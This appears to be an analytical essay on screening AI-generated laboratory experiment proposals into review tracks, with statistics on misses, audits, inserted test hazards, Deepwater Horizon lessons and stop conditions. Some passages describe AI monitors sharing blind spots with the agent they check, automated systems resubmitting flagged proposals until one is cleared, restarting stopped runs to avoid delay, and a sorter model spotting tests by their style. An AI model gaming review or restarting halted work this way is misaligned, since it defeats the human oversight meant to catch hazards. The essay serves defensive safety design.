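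The problem is worse when one model both proposes experiments and sorts them. Suppose a well-behaved model recognises 95% of hazards and drops those ideas before submission. The hazardous proposals that reach the sorter are then the ones the model failed to recognise. If the sorter is a copy of the same model, it will probably miss most of them too, so a 95% catch rate in a test on human-written proposals would greatly overstate how many it catches here.

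SciTrace runs its safety checks on the same model as the agent they check, which Swaminathan and colleagues chose to avoid a mismatch between the two. GPT-4o was the judge in every test, so when it was also the agent, the same model proposed the steps, checked them and scored the result. In an informal comparison on 60 tasks, the judge's scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.81 in biology and chemistry but only 0.62 in materials science and physics.

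However, the same system shows that a shared model can still be useful. In the Qwen tests, one model ran both SafeScientist's step-by-step monitor and SciTrace's check, and the check caught 63 of the 80 sequences that the monitor had approved. The check had the whole history and answered a different question. Giving a sorter information that the proposer did not use may therefore matter as much as using a model from another company.

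A review body can measure directly how much the two sorters' misses overlap by giving both the same 100 known hazards. If each sorter misses five and the misses are independent, the expected number of hazards missed by both is about 0.25. Three or more shared misses would happen by chance only about once in 1,700 such tests, so even this small test can expose a serious overlap. The test set should include hazardous proposals that the proposing model wrote and failed to recognise as hazardous. People would have to find these first.

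Two sorters make a better pair when they work in different ways. A language model could extract the organism, reagents and purpose from the text while fixed rules checked the materials the robots will actually load, and any disagreement between them would flag the proposal. However, the more independent the sorters' mistakes are, the more false flags they produce together. If two sorters each wrongly flagged 2% of the 99,900 harmless proposals and their mistakes were independent, they would send about 3,960 of those proposals to the committee, compared with 1,998 for one sorter.

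## Finding where misclassified proposals gather

The sorter in the earlier example flags 95 of the 100 hazardous proposals and clears the other five. Those five are hard to find among 97,907 cleared proposals if they are scattered at random, and much easier if they have something in common. They probably do, because a sorter works best on the hazards its designers had in mind.

Of the 100 hazards in the split below, 95 are familiar, such as known toxins and flammable solvents, and five come from materials or methods new to the sorter.

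| | Hazardous proposals | Sensitivity | Expected false clearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 95 | 99% | 0.95 |
| Unfamiliar | 5 | 20% | 4 |
| All | 100 | 95% | 4.95 |

About four of the five misses are unfamiliar hazards, although these make up only a twentieth of all hazards. Overall sensitivity barely reflects this. If the sorter stopped catching unfamiliar hazards, overall sensitivity would fall only from 95% to 94%. If AI systems searched more widely and 20 of every 100 hazards were unfamiliar, overall sensitivity would fall to 83% without any change in the sorter.

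The average also counts every hazard equally, regardless of how much harm it would do. If a familiar hazard did $5 million of harm and an unfamiliar one $105 million, the average harm per hazard would still be $10 million, but the five misses would account for 42% of the total harm, or about $86 million each. That is above the $49 million at which even a typical cleared proposal warrants full review.

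A review body could report sensitivity separately for unfamiliar hazards, but it would have few cases to test. If a sorter catches one of five such cases, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 4% to 62%.

The 99% and 20% figures are invented. Researchers have measured how often review bodies assign human-written studies to the wrong review track or disagree about which track is right. Evidence about new kinds of work and changes after approval comes mainly from accident investigations. Evidence about sequences of harmless steps comes from a few software tests.

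### The lightest track

More errors survive on the exempt track because nobody reads the proposals again. If a sorter wrongly sends five hazardous proposals to the expedited track and five to the exempt track, an expedited reviewer who catches 60% will miss two, while all five on the exempt track will go ahead. The recheck of VA protocols fits this pattern, with disagreements on a quarter of exempt protocols but only about 2% of full-board ones.

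A review body should worry if the exempt track goes a year without a single question, added condition or referral, because the records would look the same whether the sorting was perfect or nobody was checking it.

#### How people miss rare targets

Having someone skim the cleared proposals might not help much, because people tend to miss a target more often when it rarely appears. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues drew attention to it in 2005 with a laboratory search task. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people in that study and later ones could miss 40% or more of targets that appeared in at most a tenth of searches.

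In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches for much rarer targets, using data from a game in which players look for illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

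In the running example, one proposal in 1,000 is hazardous before sorting. After sorting, the rate is about 1 in 22 among flagged proposals and 1 in 19,600 among cleared ones. Sorting therefore makes hazards easier for the committee to find among the flagged proposals, but much harder for anyone else to find among the cleared ones. A reviewer who skimmed the cleared proposals and found 27% of their hazards would catch one or two of the five.

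People also miss more when they know only the category of what they are looking for. In one experiment in *How did I miss that?*, people searched for specific objects and for anything in certain categories. When the category targets were rarer, people missed 37.5% of them but only 5% of the specific objects. Even when both kinds were equally common, people missed 23% of the category targets and 9% of the specific objects. A reviewer given a list of named toxins and told to watch for "anything else dangerous" would probably catch a much larger share of the listed toxins than of the other dangers.

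Fatigue cannot fully explain such results. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people looked for a common and a rare target in the same task. Fatigue should have affected both, but people missed the rare one more often.

Remedies for missed rare targets have had mixed results. Wolfe's group tried seven, including slowing responses and having people search in pairs. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. But *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people often missed rare targets because they responded too quickly, and that they could catch these mistakes if allowed to correct their last answer.

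These experiments used images that people judged in seconds. Someone reading a proposal has more time to think, so hasty responses may matter less. A reviewer who reads hundreds of nearly identical plate designs is more like the participants in the experiments, but nobody appears to have measured the miss rate for that task.

### Boundaries between categories

A small misreading can change the track of a proposal close to a boundary. Vague definitions make this worse, as when 68 hospitals classified the same nursing study and disagreed over which of three tracks it belonged in.

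A boundary can also move without anyone rewriting the rule. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked people to act as IRB reviewers and judge 240 research proposals ranging from very ethical to very unethical. After 96 proposals, they made unethical ones rarer for some participants, who then rejected more of the ambiguous proposals than they had at the start. Participants who saw a steady mixture did not change.

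In a simpler version of the experiment, people judged whether dots were blue. As blue dots became rare, participants began to call purple dots blue, even when the researchers had told them to be consistent and offered to pay them for it. When blue dots became more common instead, participants called fewer borderline dots blue.

These results seem to contradict the low-prevalence effect. Cox (2026) writes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that when targets are rare in visual search, people usually report targets less often, so both correct detections and false alarms fall. In the experiments by Levari and colleagues, people reported more borderline cases. Cox examines whether feedback accounts for the difference. A review body gets little feedback on proposals it has cleared, so it can't easily predict which way its reviewers will drift. It could measure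 the drift by giving them some old borderline proposals again and comparing the new decisions with the original ones.

Misclassified proposals can gather just below a numerical limit. If 400 proposals use between 20 and 25 milligrams of an explosive and only 30 use between 25 and 30, the 25-milligram limit is affecting what people or machines propose. Most of those 400 may be sound, since the limit is supposed to encourage smaller quantities. But the same pattern would appear if proposers were splitting larger experiments to stay under the limit, so the committee should check whether any of the small proposals are parts of the same experiment.

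### Work that no category foresaw

The people who write a category can describe only the work they know about. If the work changes later, the sorter can follow the category's wording correctly and still clear a dangerous proposal.

This happened before the Deepwater Horizon disaster. On 20 April 2010, the drilling rig exploded while its crew was temporarily closing BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. As Zellmer, Mintz and Glicksman recount, the explosion killed 11 workers, and nearly 5 million barrels of oil escaped over 86 days.

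US environmental law has three levels of review that resemble the tracks for experiments. A project that could have significant effects needs an environmental impact statement. Agencies use a shorter environmental assessment to decide doubtful cases. A project in a category that normally has no significant effects gets a "categorical exclusion" and needs neither document.

The Minerals Management Service, then the offshore regulator, used categorical exclusions to approve BP's exploration plan and drilling permits for Macondo. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies, Practices* (2010) dates these exclusions to 1981 and 1986, before deepwater drilling was widespread. Companies had drilled at least 330 wells in more than 1,000 feet of water by 1986 and 3,754 by 2010, so about nine in ten were drilled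 after the exclusions were written.

The exclusion for exploration plans had exceptions for "relatively untested deepwater" and for new or unusual technology. Macondo was under almost 5,000 feet of water, but the exclusion did not specify the depth at which the deepwater exception began. An official who knew of thousands of earlier deepwater wells could have called the conditions tested.

MMS's environmental reviewers checked the site for shipwrecks, marine sanctuaries and similar features before the agency approved the plan. They did not analyse a possible spill, because broader impact statements for the region had already covered spills. Those statements discussed spills of more than 1,000 and more than 10,000 barrels, and predicted minimal effects from deepwater spills because the oil would break down before reaching shore.

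BP's plan gave a worst-case spill of 162,000 barrels a day. Another part of MMS compared that figure with BP's spill response plan, but the figure was left out of the environmental documents. The law blog Legal Planet's *Heads in Sand, Oil in Water* (2010) objected that MMS had used a minimal and optimistic regional analysis to justify not analyzing the site itself.

#### What fuller review might have changed

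A full environmental review of Macondo probably would not have prevented the blowout. The earlier impact statements were full reviews, and in them MMS had not considered a catastrophic spill reasonably foreseeable. It based that judgement on past spills in US waters, which excluded Ixtoc I, a Mexican well that blew out in 1979 and leaked for nine months. A new review would probably have started from the same data.

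It would also have focused on environmental effects, whereas the immediate causes were technical. The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling concludes that the cement at the bottom of the well failed to keep out oil and gas, and that BP's managers on the rig misread a pressure test that showed the leak. MMS had no rule requiring that test.

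However, a fuller review might have made the spill smaller. In 2000, MMS had warned in an assessment that stopping a deepwater blowout could take up to 120 days, depending partly on whether a suitable rig was available to drill a relief well. At BP's worst-case rate, 120 days would release more than 19 million barrels, nearly four times what escaped. A reviewer who combined those figures might have asked for a rig on standby or equipment to cap the well. MMS might not have insisted on either, especially as the law gave it only 30 days to decide on an exploration plan.

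After the spill, the Department of the Interior said the head of the offshore agency had told staff not to use categorical exclusions for similar deepwater drilling. Campaigners later argued that the department still relied on the exclusion for drilling in the Gulf (Earthjustice, *Gulf and Environmental Groups Call on Interior Department to End Routine Fast-Tracking*).

A review body can look for the same problem by checking whether each category is older than the methods it now covers. An exemption for cell-free protein work might date from when scientists mixed ten reactions a week by hand. If robots now run thousands under it with DNA designed by a model, someone should reread the exemption. Rapid growth in a category is a reason to reread its rules even if no accident has occurred.

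Novelty also narrows the search among cleared proposals. If 1,000 of the 100,000 proposals used something new, and all five unfamiliar hazards were among them, about 1 in 245 of the new proposals that the sorter cleared would be hazardous, compared with about 1 in 102,000 of the cleared proposals with only familiar contents.

### Harmless steps that add up

Checking ingredients one at a time leaves errors in the combinations, because the number of combinations grows quickly. A laboratory with 40 approved reagents can make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. A committee could perhaps consider every pair, but it will not consider every group of three, let alone every order in which a robot could add them.

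Tang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy*, distinguish two ways AI agents could create such hazards. A user with a harmful aim might request components that look innocuous, or an agent with a harmless goal might include a dangerous step along the way. They argue that agents often fail to account for the risks of long plans, but they do not measure how often this happens, and models have become much better at planning since the paper appeared in early 2024. The SciTrace tests do offer some evidence, since a monitor that judged each step separately approved every step in 80 dangerous sequences.

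People make the same kind of mistake. At Macondo, the well team had lost drilling fluid into the surrounding rock, so it designed a cement job that would reduce further losses but made the cement more likely to fail. The team then judged the job mainly by fluid loss, saw no further losses, and sent home the contractors who could have evaluated the cement. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, weak risk assessment led the team to solve problems without considering their combined effect.

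Software can look for cleared proposals whose materials have all appeared before but never together, and for sequences in which the product of one experiment becomes the starting material of another. The sorter has not assessed the combined work in these cases, so its earlier clearances are weak evidence that the whole is safe. Still, most new combinations will be harmless, and using one experiment's product in the next is ordinary laboratory practice.

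### Changes after approval

Changes to a proposal can leave it on the wrong review track a month after it was sorted correctly. Each change may look minor compared with the approved plan, and its reviewer may assume that the original review dealt with the main risks.

BP submitted more than ten drilling permit applications for Macondo as conditions changed. It had put the well's design through rigorous peer review before drilling but required no such review once drilling began. The chief counsel's investigators found that almost every decision that might have contributed to the blowout was made in that later period. MMS had the same weakness. It concentrated on the initial design and paid far less attention to later decisions about procedures, according to a passage from the commission's main report reproduced in *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure*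 (2011).

On 16 April, four days before the explosion, BP asked to put a cement plug about 3,000 feet below the seabed, although the normal limit was 1,000 feet. An MMS official approved the request in less than 90 minutes after speaking with BP. The official accepted BP's explanation that a piece of equipment needed the extra depth, but had no training in how to install that equipment.

The Wall Street Journal (2010) reported that BP had also requested three changes to the well within 24 hours, about a week before the explosion, and that MMS approved one of them within five minutes. These appear to be three applications in which the chief counsel's team later found obvious errors. All three gave a cement volume equal to 26 barrels, when BP planned to pump 60. The errors did not cause the blowout, but they suggest nobody was reading the applications closely. One engineer in the district office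 handled several hundred permits a year.

The investigators concluded that extra inspectors on the rig would not have prevented the Macondo blowout, and that new rules would not be enough to prevent another. In their view, the people who worked on the well lacked a culture of leadership responsibility.

A self-driving laboratory changes its plans much more often than a drilling company does. In the GPT-5 project, the team added reagents, gave the model internet access and redesigned the DNA within six months. A review body that classified the project only at the start would have assessed very little of what the robots eventually did.

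Warning signs include many amendments, approvals that take minutes, and a cluster of changes just before a deadline. An automated laboratory can also compare the instructions its robots carried out with the version the sorter cleared. This comparison is more reliable than asking the proposer whether a change was important, but it will miss changes in outside facts, such as a new finding that an approved reagent is toxic.

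### One error in many copies

Machine-generated proposals often come in families of near-copies, which makes the number of false clearances much less predictable. Suppose the 100 hazardous proposals form two families of 50, and the sorter always classifies members of a family alike but still has a 95% chance of recognising each family as hazardous.

| | 100 unrelated hazards | Two families of 50 |
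|---|---|---|
| Expected false clearances | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of no false clearances | 0.6% | 90% |
| Chance of 50 or more | Almost zero | 10% |

If the proposals came in families, the sorter would look perfect in nine years out of ten and would clear at least 50 hazardous experiments in the tenth, so a few good years would be little evidence that it was safe. A test with these 100 proposals would also be much weaker than it looked, because it would effectively contain only two different cases.

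The problem gets worse if the same model writes and sorts the proposals, since both stages would miss the same risks. But errors that share a feature are also easier to correct. Once a reviewer finds one false clearance, software can search for every proposal with the same feature and stop those that have not yet run.

A review body can look for large groups of cleared proposals that all depend on one judgement, such as a belief that a certain bacterial strain is harmless. It should check the judgements that support the most experiments first. It can do this even if no nearly identical proposal has gone wrong.

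### Revision and resubmission

A flagged proposal goes to the committee, where it may wait for weeks. An automated system built to avoid delays might withdraw the proposal, revise it and submit it again. Often this is what a review body wants, because the revision removes the hazard, but it is dangerous when the revision leaves the hazard in place.

If the sorter flags 95% of hazardous proposals and its errors are independent, a hazardous idea submitted ten times has a 40% chance of being cleared at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The system stops revising once a version is cleared, so the version that runs is the one the sorter misclassified. Repeated attempts therefore select for clearance, whether or not the proposal has become safer.

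Errors on repeated attempts are unlikely to be fully independent. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* describes an experiment in which people searched the same displays twice. When the two targets were of different kinds, people missed the same one both times in 12.8% of displays, compared with the 6.8% expected if misses were independent. When both targets were of the same kind, double misses were about as common as chance would predict.

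If 95 familiar and five unfamiliar hazards were each submitted up to ten times, a sorter that caught 95% of both kinds would eventually clear about 40 of them. A sorter that caught 99% of the familiar hazards and 20% of the unfamiliar ones would clear about 14, including all five unfamiliar ones. The 40% estimate is therefore too high if some hazards are consistently easy to recognise, though it could be too low if the system learns from each flag.

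A high number of earlier attempts is a strong warning sign of misclassification. The table assumes that every flagged proposal is resubmitted, that revisions do not change the hazard, and that the sorter has a sensitivity of 95%, a specificity of 98%, and independent errors.

| Attempt on which the sorter clears it | Hazardous | Harmless | Share hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 97,902 | 1 in 19,600 |
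| Second | 4.75 | 1,958 | 1 in 413 |
| Third | 4.5 | 39 | 1 in 10 |

A proposal cleared on the third attempt is about 2,000 times as likely to be hazardous as one cleared on the first, though the real difference would be smaller because the sorter would often flag a harmless proposal repeatedly for the same reason, and many revisions would remove real hazards. Still, a sorter that reads only the latest version ignores useful evidence. The earlier flags should stay with the proposal, and a person should confirm that the revision resolved the problems that caused them.

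### Who bears the false flags

False flags also gather, mostly in fields whose harmless work resembles dangerous work. Researchers who study infectious diseases, toxins or drug resistance are likely to receive many of them, as are vaccine and antibody researchers, whose proposals name the pathogens the work is meant to stop. The paused tuberculosis projects and antibody studies suggest how this can happen.

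Some methods are often flagged in any field, such as growing cells that survive a treatment, as in some tuberculosis research, and safety testing, which often involves making something fail on purpose. A rule that flags every unlisted material will most affect chemists who make new compounds and laboratories with few previous approvals. These are predictions based on how sorters work, because review bodies do not seem to publish false-flag rates by field.

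Average specificity can hide large differences between fields. In the running example, the sorter flags 2% of harmless proposals, or 1,998. It could reach that total by flagging 21% of harmless proposals in a few fields that together submit a twentieth of the proposals, and 1% in all other fields. Those few fields would then receive more than half of the false flags, and a harmless proposal from one of them would be 21 times as likely to be sent to the committee as one from elsewhere.

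False flags are much easier to find than false clearances, because the committee reads every flagged proposal. For each field and method, a review body can calculate the share of flagged proposals that the committee approves without changes. A high share means the rule is probably too broad, or the committee is missing the hazard that the sorter found.

Researchers complain about false flags, while false clearances usually go unnoticed, so a review body using that record will be under pressure to relax its rules where flags are most common. That could be a mistake, because those fields may also have the most real hazards. It would be safer to replace a broad rule with a more precise one. For example, reviewers could ask whether a tuberculosis strain will resist a drug that doctors still use, rather than raise the threshold for all tuberculosis work.

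Some of the harm from false flags will never appear in the committee's records. A scientist who expects a long wait may choose another topic, and an AI system rewarded for completed experiments may move towards subjects that pass review quickly. The committee would then see fewer false flags and might conclude that its sorter had improved. Counting submissions by field would reveal the decline, but the committee would need to interview researchers to learn whether the review process had caused it.

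## Auditing the proposals that skipped full review

A committee that reads only flagged proposals can count its false flags but not its false clearances. In the running example, the committee's records for the year show 2,093 flagged proposals, 95 of them hazardous. Those records would look the same whether the sorter had missed five hazardous proposals, for a sensitivity of 95%, or 900, for a sensitivity below 10%.

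Auditing a random sample of the cleared proposals gives an estimate of how many hazards the sorter missed. If auditors read 1,000 of the 97,907 cleared proposals and find one hazard, the best estimate is about 98 false clearances in total. This works only if every cleared proposal has the same chance of selection. Auditors should therefore draw the sample after the sorter has decided, and proposers shouldn't be able to predict which proposals will be chosen.

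### What a clean audit proves

If a share p of the cleared proposals is hazardous, the chance that n random audits find no hazards is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. This gives the 3/n limit used earlier to check forecasts, known as the rule of three. The limit rises to about 4.7/n if the auditors find one hazard and 6.3/n if they find two.

After 1,000 clean audits the limit is still 0.3%. At that rate, the 97,907 proposals would include about 294 hazards, and with that many misses the sorter's sensitivity would be only 24%.

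The example has five hazards among the cleared proposals. An audit of a share f of the track includes at least one with probability 1 − (1 − f)⁵, but the auditor may not recognise it. The last two columns use recognition rates of 80%, the share of harm that full review is assumed to stop in the threshold example, and 27%, the share of the rarest items that players found in the rare-target search game.

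| Proposals audited | Chance of including a hazard | Chance of finding one at 80% recognition | Chance of finding one at 27% recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 42% | 35% | 13% |
| 24,477 (a quarter) | 76% | 67% | 29% |
| 44,127 (45%) | 95% | 89% | 48% |
| All 97,907 | 100% | Almost 100% | 79% |

Auditing 45% of the track at half an hour per proposal would take about eleven people working full time, and they would probably find two or three hazards.

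Random audits can detect errors that occur at least once in every few hundred proposals. At the VA, where ten of 60 exempt protocols had needed IRB review, an audit of 17 would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one such error. If one plate in 480 broke its volume limit, as happened in the GPT-5 project, the same chance would require about 1,400 audits. But no practical audit could detect an error rate of 1 in 19,600. For experiments that could do $1 billion of harm, the threshold was 1 in 400,000. To show that the track met it, reviewers would have to read every cleared proposal for about twelve years without finding a hazard.

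The reason to audit at random is to learn about the sorter from the errors found. Audits don't pay for themselves by stopping hazards directly. An audit as thorough as full review costs $2,000 and, at a rate of 1 in 19,600, prevents about $400 of harm on average, even if it happens before the experiment runs.

Auditors can accomplish more by checking the approvals that many experiments share. A hundred projects like the GPT-5 one would require about 1,200 decisions a year about pre-approved ranges. Auditors could reread all of these decisions in 600 hours and might find a mistake that affected hundreds of plates. They would still need to check a random sample of plates to confirm that the robots had stayed within the ranges.

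### The 25% provision

The July 2026 US policy on high-risk life sciences research allows a new federal board to "randomly review and audit up to 25%" of negative attestations each year. Negative attestations are written statements in which investigators declare no concern.

If auditors read a fixed percentage of these proposals, their chance of selecting at least one false attestation depends on the number of false attestations, not on the number of sound ones. A 25% audit has a 76% chance of including at least one if there are five false attestations, and a 99.7% chance if there are 20. If there were five every year, two years of audits would have a 94% chance of including at least one.

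The provision may do more by deterring dishonest investigators, who would face a one-in-four chance of an audit and could lose federal funding as a result. New grant terms would also make compliance material to federal payment decisions, which exposes false statements to the law on defrauding the government. None of this would deter an investigator who honestly failed to recognise the danger.

However, 25% is a ceiling, so the board could audit 1% or none. Agencies must send the board the positive and negative attestations on "potential" gain-of-function proposals and on international research of concern. Read narrowly, that requirement excludes proposals that nobody suspected, so the sample may miss the ones that most need checking. To measure false clearances, the board needs the full list of negative attestations.

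The policy gave agencies until 18 October to set up the board, which must then write its own procedures. In late November, Harvard Medical School was still advising institutions to watch for agency guidance, and there appears to be no public report that the board exists. CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, says many details are still to come. Nobody outside government knows what share the board will audit, whether the audits will come before or after an award, or whether the board will publish the error rate. The board's required annual report covers only its recommendations to agencies.

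Reardon reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation worry about the policy's vague wording, so the auditors may also disagree about what counts as a false attestation. The board could have two people assess some attestations separately, and it could publish how often they agreed.

### Reading more of the doubtful cases

An audit can find far more errors for the same effort by concentrating on proposals more likely to contain them. In the earlier split between familiar and unfamiliar hazards, the sorter cleared about 979 proposals that used something new, and four of them were hazardous. The other 96,928 cleared proposals contained about one hazard.

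If auditors read 490 of the new proposals and 510 of the rest, they would have about a 94% chance of drawing at least one of the four unfamiliar hazards, compared with 4% for a simple random sample of 1,000. The improvement depends on whether the review body can tell which proposals are new. Auditors should also sample more heavily from proposals just below a numerical limit, and those cleared on a third attempt are few enough to audit in full.

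The results then need reweighting, because the auditors read half of the new proposals but only one in 190 of the others. Each hazard found among the new proposals counts as two in the track, and each one found among the others counts as 190. If the auditors found two hazards, both in new proposals, the estimate would be four false clearances. Treating the 1,000 audited proposals as a simple random sample would give an estimate of 196.

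The 510 familiar proposals are still worth reading, because auditors who looked only where they expected trouble would not find out if their expectations were wrong. Even if the auditors found no hazards in those 510, the rest of that group could still contain as many as 570.

### Inserting known hazards

A review body can measure the sorter's sensitivity directly by submitting proposals it already knows are hazardous. If the sorter flags 285 of 300 such proposals, its measured sensitivity is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of 92% to 97%. Reviewers would have to read tens of thousands of randomly chosen proposals to come close to that precision. The 300 test proposals have to be distinct, not near-copies of a few hazards.

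The US plans similar tests for DNA synthesis. DNA synthesis companies check orders for "sequences of concern", which are linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. ARI's *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) proposed that a federal agency authorise private testers to order such sequences and measure how well each company screens the orders. The White House issued a new screening policy in November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NIST will test suppliers and their screening software instead of relying on self-attestation. Those duties depend on funding, and the policy does not take full effect until October 2027.

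*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a 2030 target for 90% of providers to correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. This is a share of providers, not of orders. If a tenth of providers fail, a buyer who tries ten at random has a 65% chance of reaching at least one of them. Monrad and colleagues also want disclosures to leave bad actors unsure which providers might let an order through. A review body could likewise publish its overall test results but withhold the particular hazards its sorter misses until it has fixed the problem.

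The laboratory's control software must refuse to run a test proposal whatever the sorter decides, and the sorter must not be able to see the label that marks it as a test. Staff should withdraw most of the tests once the sorter has flagged them, because 285 extra cases would fill more than half of the committee's 500 places.

The review body should test the human auditors too, by adding known hazards to the proposals they check. Adding 50 to an audit of 1,000 cleared proposals would raise the hazard rate they see from 1 in 19,600 to about 1 in 21. The review body could then measure how many hazards the auditors recognise. The added hazards might also keep auditors more alert, since bursts of frequent targets helped people in the visual-search experiments, but the review body should expect more false alarms.

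Inserted tests cover only the hazards that someone thought to include, so a sorter that catches 95% of the tests could still miss every hazard of a kind the testers did not consider. If the sorter is a language model, it might also recognise the tests by their style. The tests would be harder to spot if each were a real, harmless proposal with one detail changed to make it dangerous.

### Incidents and near misses

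Accidents can reveal hazards that the sorter, the auditors and the test writers all missed, but they are too rare to measure the sorter's performance. If one in 100 hazardous experiments causes an accident, five false clearances a year would lead to about one accident every twenty years. Near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't, should be more common.

NIH's draft biosafety policy has plans for both. Under the current rules, institutions have 30 days to report most significant problems, though some exposures require immediate notice. NIH would require notice within 24 hours and a full report within 30 days for:

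- a confirmed or possible laboratory-acquired infection;
- a release that could endanger the community;
- any incident in a BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratory, including an equipment failure when the backup worked;
- an exposure in a BSL-2 laboratory that needs treatment specific to the agent;
- a compliance violation, such as starting work without the IBC's approval.

Reports of less serious incidents would go only to the IBC, and minor, properly cleaned spills of low-risk agents would generally need no report. Institutions would have to post incident reports online for at least five years. At present, the public can obtain them through freedom-of-information requests, according to NIH's comparison of the rules. NIH would also publish an annual summary to help people identify trends.

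Near-miss reports would be voluntary and confidential and go to a new National Biosafety Data and Safety Analysis Center. NIH would not use them for enforcement or funding decisions unless the incident led to an environmental release or an infection. This protection should encourage reporting, but the centre would hold only de-identified data, and institutions could choose which scientific details to share. The centre might learn that a certain type of pump often leaks, but not that one sorter keeps clearing experiments that use it. Each institution would have to link its own reports to the proposal, the track and the version of the sorter.

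Public reporting could also discourage audits. If an auditor found that one IBC member had approved work that needed full committee review, the institution would probably have to report a violation and post the report online. An institution that never audited would have fewer violations on its public record. Posting the number of audits beside the number of violations would make comparisons between institutions fairer.

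GovAI proposes a central registry of incidents and near misses involving both AI and biology. It would build on existing reporting systems and cover AI-enabled workflows. A registry like this would be particularly useful for automated laboratories, where there may be no scientist present to notice a near miss. The robots' software could record overfilled wells, unexpected heat and failed sensors.

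### Stopping an experiment while it runs

The stop conditions that GovAI wants for self-driving laboratories could catch a false clearance before it does harm. An automated laboratory could stop when a mixture heats up more than the proposal predicted, when a reagent's barcode doesn't match the approved list, or when bacteria grow in a well where a drug should have killed them. It should also stop when a sensor fails, because otherwise the reading from a broken thermometer would look like a steady temperature.

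A reaction can keep heating up and a culture can keep growing after the robot stops, so each condition needs a safe final state, such as cooling the mixture or sealing the plate. A person should authorise the restart, because software that could restart the run by itself might do so just to avoid the delay.

A review body has to set these limits as carefully as it sets the sorter's threshold. If one batch in 1,000 stopped without good reason, 100,000 batches a year would produce 100 false alarms, which a small team could handle. At one in 20, there would be 5,000, and staff would soon begin restarting runs without checking them. Stop conditions also do little to prevent misuse, because an experiment designed to make something dangerous may run exactly as planned.

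### After auditors find an error

Suppose an auditor finds a cleared proposal to grow a drug-resistant strain of bacteria. The language model had dropped the suffix from the strain's name, so the sorter treated it as an ordinary one. Laboratory records show that 40 cleared proposals used this strain, and nine of them have not yet run. The review body should then take these steps:

1. **Halt related work.** Stop the nine proposals and any of the others still in progress. Secure the strain and any cultures grown from it, since stopping the robots leaves those in the freezer.
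2. **Search the family.** Look for near-copies, for proposals that relied on any of the 40 as precedents, and for material sent to other laboratories. Then search for the same mistake in other strains whose names have suffixes.
3. **Change the rule.** Require the sorter to identify strains by the catalogue number in the laboratory's inventory. Run the new rule on last year's proposals first, to confirm that it flags all 40 and to count the harmless ones it would flag as well.
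4. **Re-sort past cases.** Apply the new rule to every earlier proposal whose experiment is still running, whose materials still exist or which still serves as a precedent. One decision can cover a family of near-copies that share the relevant feature.
5. **Test again.** Add variations on the error to the set of inserted tests and draw a new random sample. Earlier audits measured the old sorter and can't vouch for the new one.

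A new rule is not always the right response. If a staff member misread a clear instruction, better training or a second check would help more. If the proposal changed after approval, the problem is how the laboratory handles amendments.

A local review body should be able to tighten its rules within hours and should take longer to loosen them. Federal rules change much more slowly. The July policy requires a review at least every four years, and an automated laboratory could run thousands of rounds in that time. Until federal rules change, institutions can usually compensate by reviewing more work than those rules require.

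### When to suspend a whole category

Suspending a category after one mistaken clearance makes sense when the sorter applied the rule correctly and still cleared a dangerous experiment, because every other proposal in the category then depends on the same faulty rule. It also makes sense when nobody can determine which proposals share the error. If the sorter misapplied a sound rule and the review body can identify every affected proposal, halting those proposals should be enough.

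A high hazard rate in the audit can also justify suspending an exemption. Suppose an exempt category receives 5,000 proposals a year, and a random audit of 300 finds two unrelated hazards. The 95% confidence interval for the hazard rate runs from about 1 in 1,240 to 1 in 42. Even the low end is well above the threshold of 1 in 4,000 for an average harm of $10 million, so the category should not remain exempt. If the audit found only one hazard, the interval would start below the threshold, at about 1 in 11,900, and the review body could reasonably investigate the cause before deciding. For work that could start an epidemic, a single false clearance should be enough to suspend the category at once.

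Even without an accident, a review body should also suspend an exemption if laboratories stop supplying the records auditors need, or if the work has changed so much that the original reasons for the exemption no longer apply.

Sending the 5,000 suspended proposals to a committee with 500 places would create a backlog of years, but an expedited reviewer could read them in about 2,500 hours, slightly more than a year of full-time work. Urgent experiments could be reviewed first.

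Auditors would need about 12,000 clean audits, more than two years' worth of the repaired category's proposals, to prove statistically that the category met the threshold. Few laboratories would accept suspending the exemption for that long. The review body could instead restore it after finding the cause of the error, correcting the rule and testing the correction on new variations of the error. For the first few months, auditors could read one in four of the category's proposals before the robots ran them.
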